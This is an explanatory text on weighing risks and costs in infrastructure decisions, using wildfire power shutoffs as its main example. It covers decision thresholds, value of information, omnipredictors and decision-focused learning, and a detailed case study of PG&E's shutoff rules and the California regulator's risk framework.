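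An outage can have political effects too. With the $1 billion included, leaving the line on has an expected cost of $932,500. The regulator should therefore reverse the decision again if the anger caused by a shutoff counts for more than about $300,000. An analyst who includes political effects for only one of the options biases the comparison.

### When a better estimate would help

Suppose the engineers are unsure of the 0.0005 estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.001. The table shows the best choice under four sets of weights, including one with a much larger political weight.

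| Weights | Threshold | If p is 0.0002 | If p is 0.0005 | If p is 0.001 | Could a better estimate change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 million per life | 0.00073 | Leave on | Leave on | Shut off | Yes |
| $130 million per life | 0.00124 | Leave on | Leave on | Leave on | No |
| $13 million per life, $1 billion for political effects | 0.00034 | Leave on | Shut off | Shut off | Yes |
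| $13 million per life, $3 billion for political effects | 0.00016 | Shut off | Shut off | Shut off | No |

A more accurate fire model, like further tests on the dam, can change the decision only if the threshold lies inside the plausible range. Utilities that use the second or fourth set of weights would waste money on a better model for this decision, however uncertain the 0.0005 is. If managers at these utilities disagree with each other, they should discuss the weights.

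The same calculation shows how much a better estimate is worth. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.0002 or 0.0008, and an inspection would reveal which. With the first set of weights, the utility would leave the line on without an inspection. If it learned that p is 0.0008, it would shut the line off at a cost of $630,000 instead of accepting an expected loss of $692,000, saving $62,000. The chance of this is 50%, so the inspection is worth up to $31,000. With the $1 billion political weight, the inspection is worth up to $128,500. With a life valued at $130 million, it is worth nothing because neither result would change the decision.

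If the utility has to decide tonight and cares only about the average loss, the width of the range does not matter. A p that is equally likely to be 0.0002 or 0.0008 leads to the same choice as a p known to be 0.0005.

### Switching values and undominated options

Officials may refuse to put a figure on political effects, or may have no idea what figure to use. The analyst can then work backwards to the switching value, as with the dam:

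switching value = C/p − L

With a life valued at $13 million and p at 0.0005, the switching value is $1,260 million − $865 million, or $395 million. The regulator should shut the line off only if avoiding the political effects of a disaster is worth more than that. The switching value depends on the estimate of p, so the analyst should show it across the plausible range of p. At 0.0002 it is about $2.3 billion. At 0.001 the utility should shut the line off even if political effects are given no weight.

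The analyst can also remove options that nobody should choose, whatever weights they give to the consequences. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every kind of consequence and better on at least one. Suppose the utility could also send out crews to watch for sparks, which would cut the chance of a disaster by 20%, or make its circuit breakers more sensitive, which would cut it by 60% but cause some short outages.

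| Option | Chance of a disaster | Expected deaths | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0025 | $400,000 |
| Leave on, with crews watching | 1 in 2,500 | 0.0020 | $470,000 |
| Leave on, with sensitive breakers | 1 in 5,000 | 0.0015 | $260,000 |
| Shut off | None | 0.0100 | $500,000 |

Sensitive breakers dominate two of the other options, using crews and simply leaving the line on. The regulator's display therefore needs only the last two rows, for sensitive breakers and shutting the line off. The choice between them depends on how bad a disaster would be beyond its deaths and damage. Shutting the line off is now worthwhile only if those further effects count for more than about $1.75 billion, so the $1 billion weight that justified a shutoff when there were two options is no longer enough.

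An option that is dominated at the best estimate of p may not be dominated at other values. Leaving the line on should return to the display if p is 0.0002, because it then costs $4,000 less than using sensitive breakers. An option can also seem dominated because the table omits something people care about, such as the nuisance of short outages.

A utility with thousands of lines has a further problem, because the harm from shutting off one line depends on which others are on. Piansky, Molzahn and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data*, simulated shutoffs on a synthetic grid laid out along the routes of California's real transmission lines. One method shut off every line whose fire-risk score exceeded a fixed threshold. The other searched for the combination of shutoffs that would cut off the least electricity for the same total risk, and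 it cut off about 80% less than the threshold method.

A threshold on risk alone ignores C, so it treats a line that is a town's only supply like one whose customers could get power by another route. The 80% figure may overstate the gain in practice, since Piansky and colleagues set the threshold low enough to shut off 10 to 100 times as many lines as utilities have historically. They also assumed that faults were equally likely everywhere on the grid. The optimiser also included a value judgement, because it counted every unit of lost electricity equally, whether it would have powered a hospital or a car wash.

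### Risk attitude

Expected loss equates a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $865 million in a fire with a certain loss of $432,500. A utility that could easily pay the smaller sum but would go bankrupt after the fire has good reason to consider the fire risk worse. Paté-Cornell insists that analysts include such extremes even when their probabilities look small.

One common way to represent an aversion to large losses is to replace each loss x with a larger "felt" loss:

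D(x) = R(e^(x/R) − 1)

R is the decision-maker's risk tolerance, in dollars. If R is very large, D(x) is almost the same as x and the decision-maker cares only about the average loss. If R is $1 billion, losing another $100 million after losing $900 million feels about 2.5 times as bad as losing $100 million on its own. Under this formula, the measure of risk aversion introduced earlier, −U″/U′, equals 1/R at every level of loss.

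With a risk tolerance R of $1 billion and a life valued at $13 million, the felt loss from the fire is $1,375 million. The cost of a shutoff barely changes because it is small compared with R. The threshold falls from 0.00073 to 0.63/1,375, or about 0.00046, so the utility should shut the line off even without any political weight. With R at $2 billion, the threshold is 0.00058 and the line stays on. The decision changes at an R of about $1.2 billion.

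A software supplier cannot pick R on technical grounds, because it depends on who bears the loss. A national government could spread $865 million over 340 million people at less than $3 each, so it has little reason to be risk-averse about this particular fire. The county where the fire would happen has much more reason to be. A risk-averse decision would also still lead to an average of 15 more deaths over 2,000 such nights, and the families of people who die in outages may not share the utility's fear of bankruptcy. If a regulator has already added $1 billion because large disasters are especially frightening, applying D(x) for the same reason counts that fear twice.

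### Can one forecast serve everyone?

A company might sell one fire forecast to hundreds of utilities with different thresholds. Real models make errors, and an error that hardly matters to one utility can be disastrous for another, so some utilities may need a separate model. None would need one if the forecast gave the true probability for every line, because each utility could then compare that probability with its own threshold.

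Suppose a model rounds every probability below 1% down to zero. For a line with a true probability of 0.002, this worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000004. But a utility with a shut-off threshold of 0.00073 would wrongly leave the line on, at an average cost of $1.1 million. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proved more generally that optimising forecasts for one score, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee good decisions for every possible user. Well-calibrated forecasts can guarantee that no user does much worse over time than by relying on the average failure rate.

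Calibration is a low standard. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that a forecast that gives every case the average rate is calibrated but provides no information about individual cases. Suppose half of a utility's lines run through forest and each has a 0.0009 chance of starting a fire, while the other half cross grassland and each has a 0.0001 chance. A model that gives every line 0.0005 is calibrated, but a utility with the 0.00073 threshold would leave the forest lines on and lose about $150,000 per forest line each night.

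Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, proposed a higher standard. An omnipredictor is one model whose predictions each user can turn into decisions nearly as good as those from a model trained specially for that user. In symbols, for every loss function ℓ in some large family,

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min E[ℓ(y, h(x))] + ε

Here x is what is known about a line, y is whether the line starts a fire, and f(x) is the predicted probability that it does. The function k picks the action that would be best for this user if f(x) were the true probability. The minimum is taken over a set H of competing rules h, such as all scorecards based on wind and vegetation, and ε is a small allowance for error. According to *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026), this formulation "effectively decouples the tasks of prediction and action".

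Compared with a perfect forecast, a false alarm adds a loss of C and a missed failure adds a loss of L − C (*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, 2021). Dividing both by L gives penalties of θ and 1 − θ, where θ = C/L is the user's threshold. Apart from some technicalities, every bounded score that rewards honest probabilities is a mixture of these single-threshold penalties. This link, which Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) use in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, is why the definition makes sense for thresholds. A model that does well at every threshold therefore does well for every user facing a yes-or-no event.

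### How to build one, and what the proofs assume

Gopalan and colleagues built their omnipredictors with multicalibration, an idea from research on fairness. A multicalibrated model is calibrated overall and also within many overlapping groups, such as forest lines, old lines and lines on steep slopes. In the example above, checking the forest lines separately would expose the error. The researchers proved that any multicalibrated model is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that satisfy a mild smoothness condition. A loss is convex, roughly, if each equal step away from the best action adds at least as much penalty as the step before.

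The guarantee only compares the omnipredictor with the rules in H. If none of those rules uses the age of the insulators, the omnipredictor may also fail to account for how much age matters. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that performing as well as every conceivable rule would require learning the true probabilities, which takes an impractical amount of data when there are many inputs.

Early methods needed far too much data even with a limited H. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), one required a number of examples proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error would take 1,024 times as many. The best possible rate for a single loss function is 1/ε², at which halving the error takes only four times as many. Gibbs and Tibshirani reached essentially that rate for all bounded scores at once, so serving every user can take little more data than serving one. They also proved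 that multicalibration is a strictly harder goal.

Many of the data-efficient methods produced randomised predictions, so two identical power lines could get different probabilities by chance. A utility would struggle to defend that at a public inquiry. Noarov and Roth (2026) showed in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that a model with fixed predictions can be just as data-efficient.

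These results on data efficiency assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) dropped this assumption and considered forecasts made one at a time against the worst possible sequence of events. They proved that no forecaster can then serve every user, even when H contains only two simple rules. For any forecaster, there is a sequence of cases and a threshold, identifiable only afterwards, at which it keeps making mistakes while one of the simple rules makes none. The problem disappears if the forecaster has a finite list of users' losses in advance. A changing climate is unlikely to be as bad as the worst case, but a supplier of fire forecasts would still be wise to ask utilities for their thresholds before building the model.

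An omnipredictor can also support good decisions when its probabilities are misleading. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that its probabilities need not be right even on average. Suppose half of a set of pumps will certainly fail and half certainly won't, but no rule in H can tell them apart. A model that gives every pump a 50% chance of failure does as well as any of those rules. If an engineer then corrects the prediction to 100% for the pumps that will fail and leaves the rest at 50%, decisions can only improve, so the model is still an omnipredictor. Its average prediction is now 75%, although 50% of the pumps fail. An official who reads the probabilities, or quotes them to the public, needs a separate guarantee of calibration.

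Decisions are harder when there are several kinds of failure. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a forecast can be well calibrated for each outcome separately, such as no fire, a small fire and a disaster, and still serve some users badly. One method described in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) needs about 1/ε^(K+1) examples for K outcomes, where ε is the error. With five outcomes, halving the error would take 64 times as much data.

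The rarity of disasters is a bigger obstacle for the power line. The proofs scale losses so that the largest is about 1, which makes the loss from a shutoff about 0.0007. A utility that shut off every line every night would therefore always be within 0.0007 of the best policy, so a guarantee with an ε of 0.01 would be uninformative. An ε of 0.0001 would be useful, but at the 1/ε² rate it needs roughly 100 million examples. For a water utility that replaces mains with a 5% chance of bursting, an ε of 0.01 is informative and needs about 10,000. A single predictor that works for every set of weights is therefore a realistic aim for common failures. For rare disasters, users still depend on fault trees and fragility curves, which these theorems do not cover.

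### Checking a forecast against decisions

A utility that buys a model may only be able to check and adjust its outputs. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe two benefits that perfect calibration would give any user. The user would have "no surprises", because the average loss would match what the forecasts implied, and "no regrets", because no other way of acting on the same forecasts would do better.

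No finite set of records can confirm the second property if users may adjust the forecasts however they like, but it can be tested if the adjustments must keep the forecasts in the same order. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that isotonic regression, a standard correction that fits a rising step curve from the model's scores to the observed failure rates, does about as well as the best order-preserving correction for every user at once. A water utility could apply isotonic regression to a purchased pipe model without knowing how the model works.

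If the possible actions are known, a weaker check is enough. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that a decision needs only one test for each possible action. For a shutoff, the utility would compare predicted and actual fires separately for nights when the forecast favoured shutting off the line and nights when it favoured leaving it on. If they match in both groups, acting on the forecast at face value is the safest policy in the worst case.

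That result assumes that users are risk-neutral. A risk-averse utility can replace L with D(L) if the fire can have only one size. If fires vary in size, the utility needs a probability for each size, because the average loss doesn't show how likely the large losses are, and those concern it most. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) shows how a user can use suitably calibrated predictions to work out how often each level of loss will occur, though not when. The utility could then compare policies by their worst outcomes as well as their averages.

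### Training a model on the decision

Decision-focused learning starts from the opposite end. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, train a model to minimise the cost of the decisions it leads to, whether or not its predictions are accurate. Their measure of error, called the SPO loss, is

true cost of the chosen option − true cost of the best option

Suppose an operator must send power along line A or line B during a storm. The true expected costs are $10,000 for A and $12,000 for B.

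| | Predicted cost of A | Predicted cost of B | Choice | SPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $5,000 | $6,000 | A | $0 |
| Model 2 | $11,500 | $11,000 | B | $2,000 |

Model 2 is far more accurate, so ordinary training would select it, but decision-focused training would select Model 1 because Model 1's large errors do not affect the decision.

The SPO loss is hard to minimise directly because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged, which gives the training algorithm no information about how to adjust the model. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore devised a smoother substitute, SPO+, and proved that under mild conditions, with enough data, minimising it leads to the same result as minimising the SPO loss. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) later bounded how far the resulting decisions can fall short when data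 is limited. The method requires an objective that is linear in the predicted quantities, such as a total of costs.

In tests on finding shortest paths and choosing investments, the gains from decision-focused training were largest when the model was too simple to fit the real relationship (misspecified). A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and decision-focused training puts the errors where they harm the decision least. *Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* (2024) likewise attributes the method's advantage to its tolerance of error on unimportant quantities. With a flexible model and plenty of data, ordinary training gets close to the true expected costs, so decision-focused training helps less.

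The errors it tolerates can matter when the decision changes. Suppose the operator in the example gets a backup generator that costs $8,000 to run. Model 1 still predicts $5,000 for line A, so the operator uses the line and pays $10,000. With Model 2, the operator runs the generator, which is now the right choice.

A change in the value weights can do the same. Suppose the $10,000 for line A consists of $3,500 of damage and 0.0005 expected deaths at $13 million each, while the $12,000 for line B is all damage. If the regulator doubles the value of a life, A costs $16,500 and B becomes the better choice. A model trained to predict only the total cannot adapt, since nobody can recover the 0.0005 deaths from a prediction of $5,000. Predicting deaths and damage separately helps only partly, because training under the old weights did not correct errors that had no effect on the old choice. The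 heavy weight on failures in the Ljubljana pipe model caused a milder form of this problem.

The operator can retrain the model under the new weights if it has kept the original records, but not while officials are debating an evacuation. The method also weakens accountability. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) argues that simple linear versions keep the path from inputs to decisions explainable, which matters where someone may be legally liable. But an official who rejects the recommendation still has no trustworthy probability to combine with different weights.

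Decision-focused learning suits routine choices with an agreed objective, such as scheduling repair crews to minimise travel time. For shutoffs and evacuations, where officials may change the weights or disagree about them, the calibrated probability and the consequence profile should come from models trained without those weights. A utility could run a decision-focused model alongside them. If the two approaches recommend different actions, the utility's engineers should check whether the simpler calibrated model is missing something before anyone acts on either recommendation.

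## A working example: fire risk and power shutoffs in California

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies electricity to about 16 million people in northern and central California. In November 2018 one of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E has since used public safety power shutoffs much more, turning off lines during dry, windy weather so that they cannot start a fire.

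In October 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers at a time, and to nearly a million in the largest shutoff. Its website crashed, its outage maps were wrong, and tens of thousands of customers received no warning. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities, fined PG&E $106 million in 2021 for these failures. After investigating the 2019 shutoffs, the CPUC also ordered utilities to quantify the benefits and risks of shutting off power.

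Utilities must report to the CPUC after each shutoff. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2025) describes one that lasted from 22 to 24 January 2025 in Kern County, at the southern end of the company's territory. PG&E (2026) has also reported on a shutoff on 15 July 2026.

### From weather to a fire probability

PG&E breaks a catastrophic fire down into smaller events, as engineers do with a dam failure. A fault has to cause an outage, the outage has to start a fire, and the fire has to grow out of control:

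P(catastrophic fire) = P(outage) × P(ignition | outage) × P(catastrophic | ignition)

Suppose that in one windy hour a stretch of line has a 2% chance of an outage, 5% of such outages start a fire, and 40% of fires in that weather become catastrophic. Multiplying these gives a 0.04% chance, or 1 in 2,500, that the line starts a catastrophic fire in that hour.

For each place and hour, the outage model estimates the chance of an outage from each cause and adds these chances together. PG&E trained version 5.0 on every hour since 2008, a period with more than 550,000 outages. It gave recent years the most weight so that the estimates would reflect dying trees, ageing equipment and recent pruning. The inputs include wind speed, soil moisture, the age of poles, and satellite measurements of trees tall enough to hit a line.

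The table gives the model's ROC AUC, the ranking score used earlier for pipe models, in areas with a high fire risk.

| Cause of outage | Version 4.0 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Structural failure of equipment | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Electrical failure of equipment | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Animals and third parties | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Unknown | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| No outage | 0.67 | 0.69 |
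| Average | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The model is best at predicting when trees and branches will hit a line, which depends heavily on wind. It is much worse at predicting problems caused by animals and third parties, such as a driver who hits a pole. The table includes no test of calibration, but a utility also needs calibrated probabilities if it compares them with a fixed threshold.

A separate machine-learning model estimates the chance that an outage starts a fire. The last factor comes from the Fire Potential Index, which uses weather, terrain, vegetation type and the moisture in live and dead plants to estimate the probability that a fire becomes large or catastrophic. Under PG&E's working definition, a catastrophic fire spreads rapidly, is hard to control, and threatens lives and property. A fire could meet that definition whether it threatens one ranch or a whole town, so the product of the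 three factors doesn't measure how much people would lose.

### The shutoff rule

PG&E considers shutting off a local distribution line only if the forecast meets all of these minimum conditions:

- sustained wind above 19 miles per hour
- relative humidity below 30%
- moisture below 9% in dead twigs and below 12% in larger dead branches
- a satellite measure of how green the vegetation is below 0.36
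- a Fire Potential Index above 0.22

Any one of the following is then enough to justify a shutoff:

- a catastrophic fire probability score above 7
- simulated fires that exceed set limits for flame length (10 feet) and speed of spread (0.375 miles per hour)
- a dangerous tree or a serious equipment fault that crews have not yet dealt with

Technosylva, a wildfire modelling company, runs more than 100 million of these simulations a day for PG&E. The weather also has to be bad enough across at least 140 map cells of 0.7 square kilometres each.

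A threshold higher than 7 would leave more customers with power but prevent fewer fires. PG&E says it set its thresholds by studying past weather, the fire risk that shutoffs would have avoided, and the customers they would have affected. Choosing 7 was therefore a value judgement as well as a technical one. PG&E's diagram of the rule doesn't give a probability for the 7 or a value for a death or an hour without power, so an outsider cannot tell from it how the company weighed deaths against outages.

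PG&E's rule for high-voltage transmission lines has separate thresholds for equipment failures and for trees, with underlying values of 0.0025 and 0.0045. If these are probabilities of a catastrophic fire starting at a single tower, the stricter threshold implies that such a fire is at most 400 times as bad as a shutoff (1/0.0025). The ratio would be lower for a whole line, because a line has many towers that could start a fire.

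A fire does the same harm whether a tree or a broken part started it, so having a separate threshold for each cause is odd. PG&E could leave a line on when a tower just below both thresholds has a combined probability of almost 0.007, yet it would shut off a line because of a tower with a probability of 0.0026 from the cause with the lower threshold alone. Known errors in one of the models might justify the difference, but PG&E would need to explain them.

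The simulation criterion lets PG&E shut off a distribution line even where a fault is unlikely. PG&E argues that animals, third parties and flying debris are hard to forecast, and the low ROC score for animals and third parties supports this. The criterion guards against causes of faults that the probability model misses, like a rule that a dam's backup generators must be in separate rooms. But every shutoff leaves people without power, whereas separating generators harms nobody, so PG&E has more reason to check that its precaution prevents enough harm to justify the outages.

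A lead meteorologist reviews the models alongside federal fire warnings and live weather readings, then briefs a company officer. The officer, not the software, decides whether to shut off the power and is accountable for that decision.

### Comparing the fire with the outage

PG&E also compares the harm from a fire with the harm from an outage. Its Risk-Benefit Tool scores both, using the same weights.

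| | Weight | Harm from a fire | Harm from a shutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50% | Deaths, from the largest number of people affected in the simulations | Deaths, from the total time customers spend without power |
| Reliability | 25% | Not counted | Time without power, with extra weight for critical customers |
| Money | 25% | Damage, from the largest number of buildings affected in the simulations | Cost of carrying out the shutoff, plus an estimated cost per customer |

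For the January shutoff, the fire scored 4,265 and the outage scored 852, a ratio of 5. PG&E treats any ratio above 1 as support for a shutoff.

The ratio is misleading, however, because the tool assumes that every line starts a fire and uses the worst simulated fire for each one. If each line had a 10% chance of starting that fire, the expected fire score would be about 427, half the score for the outage. The expected fire score would outweigh the outage score only if the chance of ignition averaged at least 20%. PG&E has a model that estimates the chance of ignition, but the tool does not use it.

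Some of the tool's other assumptions favour leaving the power on. Its simulations cover only the first eight hours of a fire, which PG&E warns can significantly understate the risk. If the full fire deserved a score 50 times as high, the break-even chance of ignition would fall to 0.4%. The tool also leaves out the power cuts that a fire would cause. The January shutoff may well have been justified, but the ratio of 5 doesn't establish that.

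The estimate of deaths from an outage is also uncertain. PG&E bases it on its own shutoffs from 2019 to 2021 and on other large outages, including the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and the outages caused by Hurricane Irma in 2017. Customers usually get some warning of a planned shutoff, so it may be less deadly than a sudden blackout of the same length. But official counts often miss deaths that outages cause indirectly, as they probably did in Texas.

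PG&E gives extra weight to customers at greater risk, such as those who use medical equipment at home. In the formulas it lists, this adjustment multiplies the reliability and money terms but not the expected deaths. This is strange, because the main reason to give a ventilator user extra weight is that an outage could kill them.

PG&E's meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below 1, so the tool does not control the decision either. The company considered less disruptive precautions, including extra tree work and stopping circuit breakers from automatically restoring power after a fault. It concluded that these would not reduce the risk enough on their own, but gave no comparable scores for them. A shutoff can look worthwhile compared with doing nothing and still be worse than a less disruptive precaution, as the choice between a shutoff and sensitive breakers showed.

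### Results of the January shutoff

PG&E began turning off the power at 17:37 on 22 January and declared the weather safe at 08:17 on 24 January. Restoring power took another 2.2 hours on average, so a customer cut off at the start would typically have been without power for about 41 hours. The shutoff affected 583 customers. A customer is one meter, which may serve a whole household. Gusts reached 46 miles per hour. Crews inspected the lines afterwards and found no damage or hazards, such as branches caught in the wires.

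This gives no evidence that the shutoff prevented a fire, but it does not show that the shutoff was a mistake either. The company had to decide before it knew how strong the wind would be, and a precaution against an unlikely event will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

PG&E would learn more from inspections if it pooled the results over many shutoffs. The wind blows just as hard on a line without power, so the damage that crews find is a rough guide to how many outages there would have been had the power stayed on. If the outage model had predicted 40 outages from damage on those lines and crews found 5 damaged places, the model would probably be overestimating outages. PG&E cannot use the same inspections to test the ignition model, because a line without power cannot start a fire. It has to test that model using outages on lines it did not shut off, usually in milder weather.

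The 583 customers included 473 homes and 94 businesses. The shutoff also cut power to 33 critical facilities and infrastructure sites. PG&E gives two figures for affected customers in its Medical Baseline programme, which supports people with medical needs for electricity. Its summary lists 26 and a later section lists 94, so these customers made up either 5% or 20% of the affected homes. The company needs an accurate count to estimate the harm, because they are among the customers most endangered by a 41-hour outage.

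A shutoff burdens some people more than others, even when the risk estimates are right. People on rural lines in fire-prone hills lose power, while towns downwind keep theirs and get some of the benefit. PG&E opened a centre in Kern County for people affected by the outage, and it received about 500 visitors. Such centres can reduce the harm, but they are less useful to people who cannot leave home.

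### Weighted scores for long-term spending

Utilities can reduce the need for shutoffs by insulating power lines or burying them. This is expensive, and customers pay for it through their bills. The CPUC holds a general rate case for each large utility, currently every four years, to decide how much the utility may spend. In 2014 the CPUC began requiring utilities to report their main safety risks, and their plans for reducing them, before each rate case.

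The CPUC approved a common method in 2018, as part of a settlement with the utilities and consumer groups. At its centre was a multi-attribute value function, a formula for combining different kinds of harm into one score. As the CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022) explains, each utility chose a range for each kind of harm, such as 0 to 100 deaths, and converted the expected harm to a scale from 0 to 100. It then multiplied the result by a weight and added up the products:

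score = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of one kind of harm, sᵢ is the scaling function that converts it, and wᵢ is its weight. The CPUC required a weight of at least 40% for safety but left the other choices largely to the utilities. A utility could build in its own attitude to risk by choosing a curved scaling function, which would make one large disaster count for more than many small accidents with the same total harm.

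The CPUC illustrates the method with an accident that kills 20 people, causes 500 million customer-minutes of outages and costs $1 billion. The hypothetical utility gives safety a weight of 50% over a range of 100 deaths. It gives reliability and money 25% each, over ranges of 2 billion customer-minutes and $2 billion. The CPUC later replaced the resulting scores with standard dollar values. The table compares the two, using the CPUC's illustrative figures of $10 million per death and $2.50 per customer-minute.

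| | Amount of harm | Weighted score | Share of score | Dollar value | Share of dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 10 | 35% | $200 million | 8% |
| Outages | 500 million minutes | 6.25 | 22% | $1.25 billion | 51% |
| Financial loss | $1 billion | 12.5 | 43% | $1 billion | 41% |
| Total | | 28.75 | | $2.45 billion | |

The weighted scores imply dollar values for deaths and outages. A loss of $1 billion scores 12.5 points, so each point is worth $80 million. Each death scores half a point, or $40 million, four times the $10 million in the dollar method. A minute without power is valued at $1. Moving to standard dollar values made these valuations explicit, but in this example it also made deaths count for much less and outages for much more.

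The 40% minimum for safety did little to control the implied value of a life, because it applied to the weight and not to the range. If the utility halved the range for deaths to 50 but kept the weight at 50%, the implied value would double to $80 million. With a range of 400 deaths, it would fall to $10 million. The original and both variations comply with the rule. The same problem arose when the estimated deaths at the dam fell and the analyst kept the old weights.

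### The move to dollar values

In December 2022 the CPUC replaced the weighted scores for long-term safety spending. Its staff had found that recent filings implied a value of about $100 million per life, roughly ten times the figures in government and industry guidance. The higher value made some safety projects look more worthwhile. The old scores could be used to rank projects by risk reduced per dollar, but not to tell whether any project was worth its cost.

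Utilities now normally use the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.8 million for 2021. They may choose another value within a federal health department's range, which was $5.4 million to $17.5 million at the time, if they justify it and show how much it changes the results. They estimate the cost of outages with a calculator from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which distinguishes homes from businesses and short outages from long ones.

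Southern California Edison opposed the change, arguing that setting a specific value for life raised ethical issues and that anyone who wanted dollar figures could already convert the scores. The CPUC replied that the old scores also put a value on life, but only implicitly. This is a convincing argument for stating the value openly, but it doesn't show that $11.8 million is the right value.

Sempra, which owns the gas and electric utilities around San Diego and Los Angeles, was more open to standard values. It wanted utilities to remain free to give extra weight to catastrophes. Both companies wanted the CPUC to settle questions about risk attitude and acceptable risk early. The CPUC postponed those questions, which left utilities free to choose their own scaling functions.

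Consumer and community groups mostly supported dollar values but raised concerns. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), which represents residential and small business customers, pointed out that the old method could include harms that have no agreed price. Protect Our Communities Foundation warned that utilities could manipulate the results by choosing a value of life from the permitted range. The Public Advocates Office, a consumer advocate within the CPUC, wanted a trial before the change became final. The CPUC rejected a full trial and required PG&E to demonstrate the method at a workshop.

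The new prices have gaps. The Berkeley calculator could not accurately value outages longer than 16 hours, such as the 41-hour shutoff in Kern County. The CPUC also had no agreed value for illness from wildfire smoke. It found no suitable standard for interruptions to gas supplies, so utilities generally kept the values implied by their old weighted scores.

The change applied to rate cases and the risk reports that precede them. PG&E's shutoff tool still used weights of 50%, 25% and 25% in January 2025, more than two years after the CPUC had abandoned such weights for long-term spending. Anyone comparing burying a line with repeatedly shutting it off would therefore have found burial valued in dollars and shutoffs in points.

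### Risk attitude and the benefit-cost ratio

The CPUC addressed risk attitude again in a May 2024 decision. According to the CPUC, the decision updated the rules for scaling risks and for discounting future costs and benefits. It also identified best practices for modelling the largest wildfires, after the CPUC examined whether losses from those fires follow a power law.

In a simple power law, fires above ten times a given cost are one-tenth as common as fires above that cost. Fires costing between $1 billion and $10 billion then add as much to the average loss as fires costing between $10 million and $100 million. An analyst who ignores the largest fires would miss much of the risk. But few such fires are on record, so the average depends heavily on how large the analyst assumes a fire can get.

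The main measure of a project's value is now the benefit-cost ratio, which is the dollar value of the harm the project prevents divided by its cost. Suppose a utility could spend $2 million insulating a line and prevent $1 million of losses on average. The ratio is 0.5, so the project isn't worth its cost. If the utility's scaling function gives large fires extra weight and raises the benefit to $3 million, the ratio becomes 1.5.

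The CPUC's *Phase 4 Decision* (2025) makes this difference easier to see by requiring utilities to submit their data without risk scaling and allowing them to add a scaled version. In the example, a regulator with both versions could see that the case for the project depends on the utility's aversion to large fires. She could then ask whether customers share that aversion, since they would pay for the work.

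The 2025 decision also requires utilities to show consequences as probability distributions and to calculate the risk that would remain after their projects. They must present the best set of projects for budgets of 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of their forecast costs. If the last 5% of a $2 billion budget, or $100 million, would prevent only $50 million of harm, the regulator can see that this spending exceeds its benefit. These comparisons depend on the quality of the underlying estimates, but they let the regulator consider the cost of extra safety separately from the utility's case for its whole plan.

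The CPUC has not made the ratio binding. Utilities may choose a project for other reasons, such as legal requirements, a shortage of workers or doubts about the model, if they explain those reasons. This lets a utility consider harms that have not been given a monetary value, but it also lets the utility overrule an inconvenient result.

### How much risk is acceptable?

On 30 April 2026 the CPUC opened a new proceeding to consider, among other things, a formal standard for risk tolerance. In 2025 it had defined the term, without adopting a standard, as the most risk that ratepayers would accept after a utility's safety work, "weighed against the costs" of reducing it further.

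The definition does not specify whether the standard would be a fixed limit, like the British one on individual risk, or something closer to a benefit-cost test. The CPUC will have to choose, because the two can lead to opposite decisions about a remote village that is expensive to protect.

Electricity bills are a major reason for the new proceeding. According to the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Refine the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2026), wildfire prevention made up about 19% of a typical PG&E household's bill at the end of 2024. Across the three largest electric utilities, it cost households about $250 to $490 a year. Energy Central reports that Commissioner Darcie Houck warned against "risk reduction at any cost". Another commissioner told a meeting earlier that month that, after paying rent, some of the poorest households in Fresno spend up to 75% of their remaining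 money on electricity.

The CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) asks whether a standard should cover only catastrophes, whether it should use the risks of everyday life as a benchmark, and whether utilities should be able to fund a project with a benefit-cost ratio below 1. Everyday risks would be easy for the public to understand, but they may be a poor benchmark. People choose to drive and benefit from it, while a family living under a power line has little control over whether the line starts a fire.

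Consumer advocates disagree about whether to have a standard at all. TURN told the CPUC that the work would be "mired in intractable problems". The Mussey Grade Road Alliance (MGRA, 2026), a community group from fire-prone San Diego County, has called risk tolerance an urgent issue. Two groups of large energy users, EPUC and Indicated Shippers (2026), want a durable but flexible framework that would help balance safety with affordable bills.

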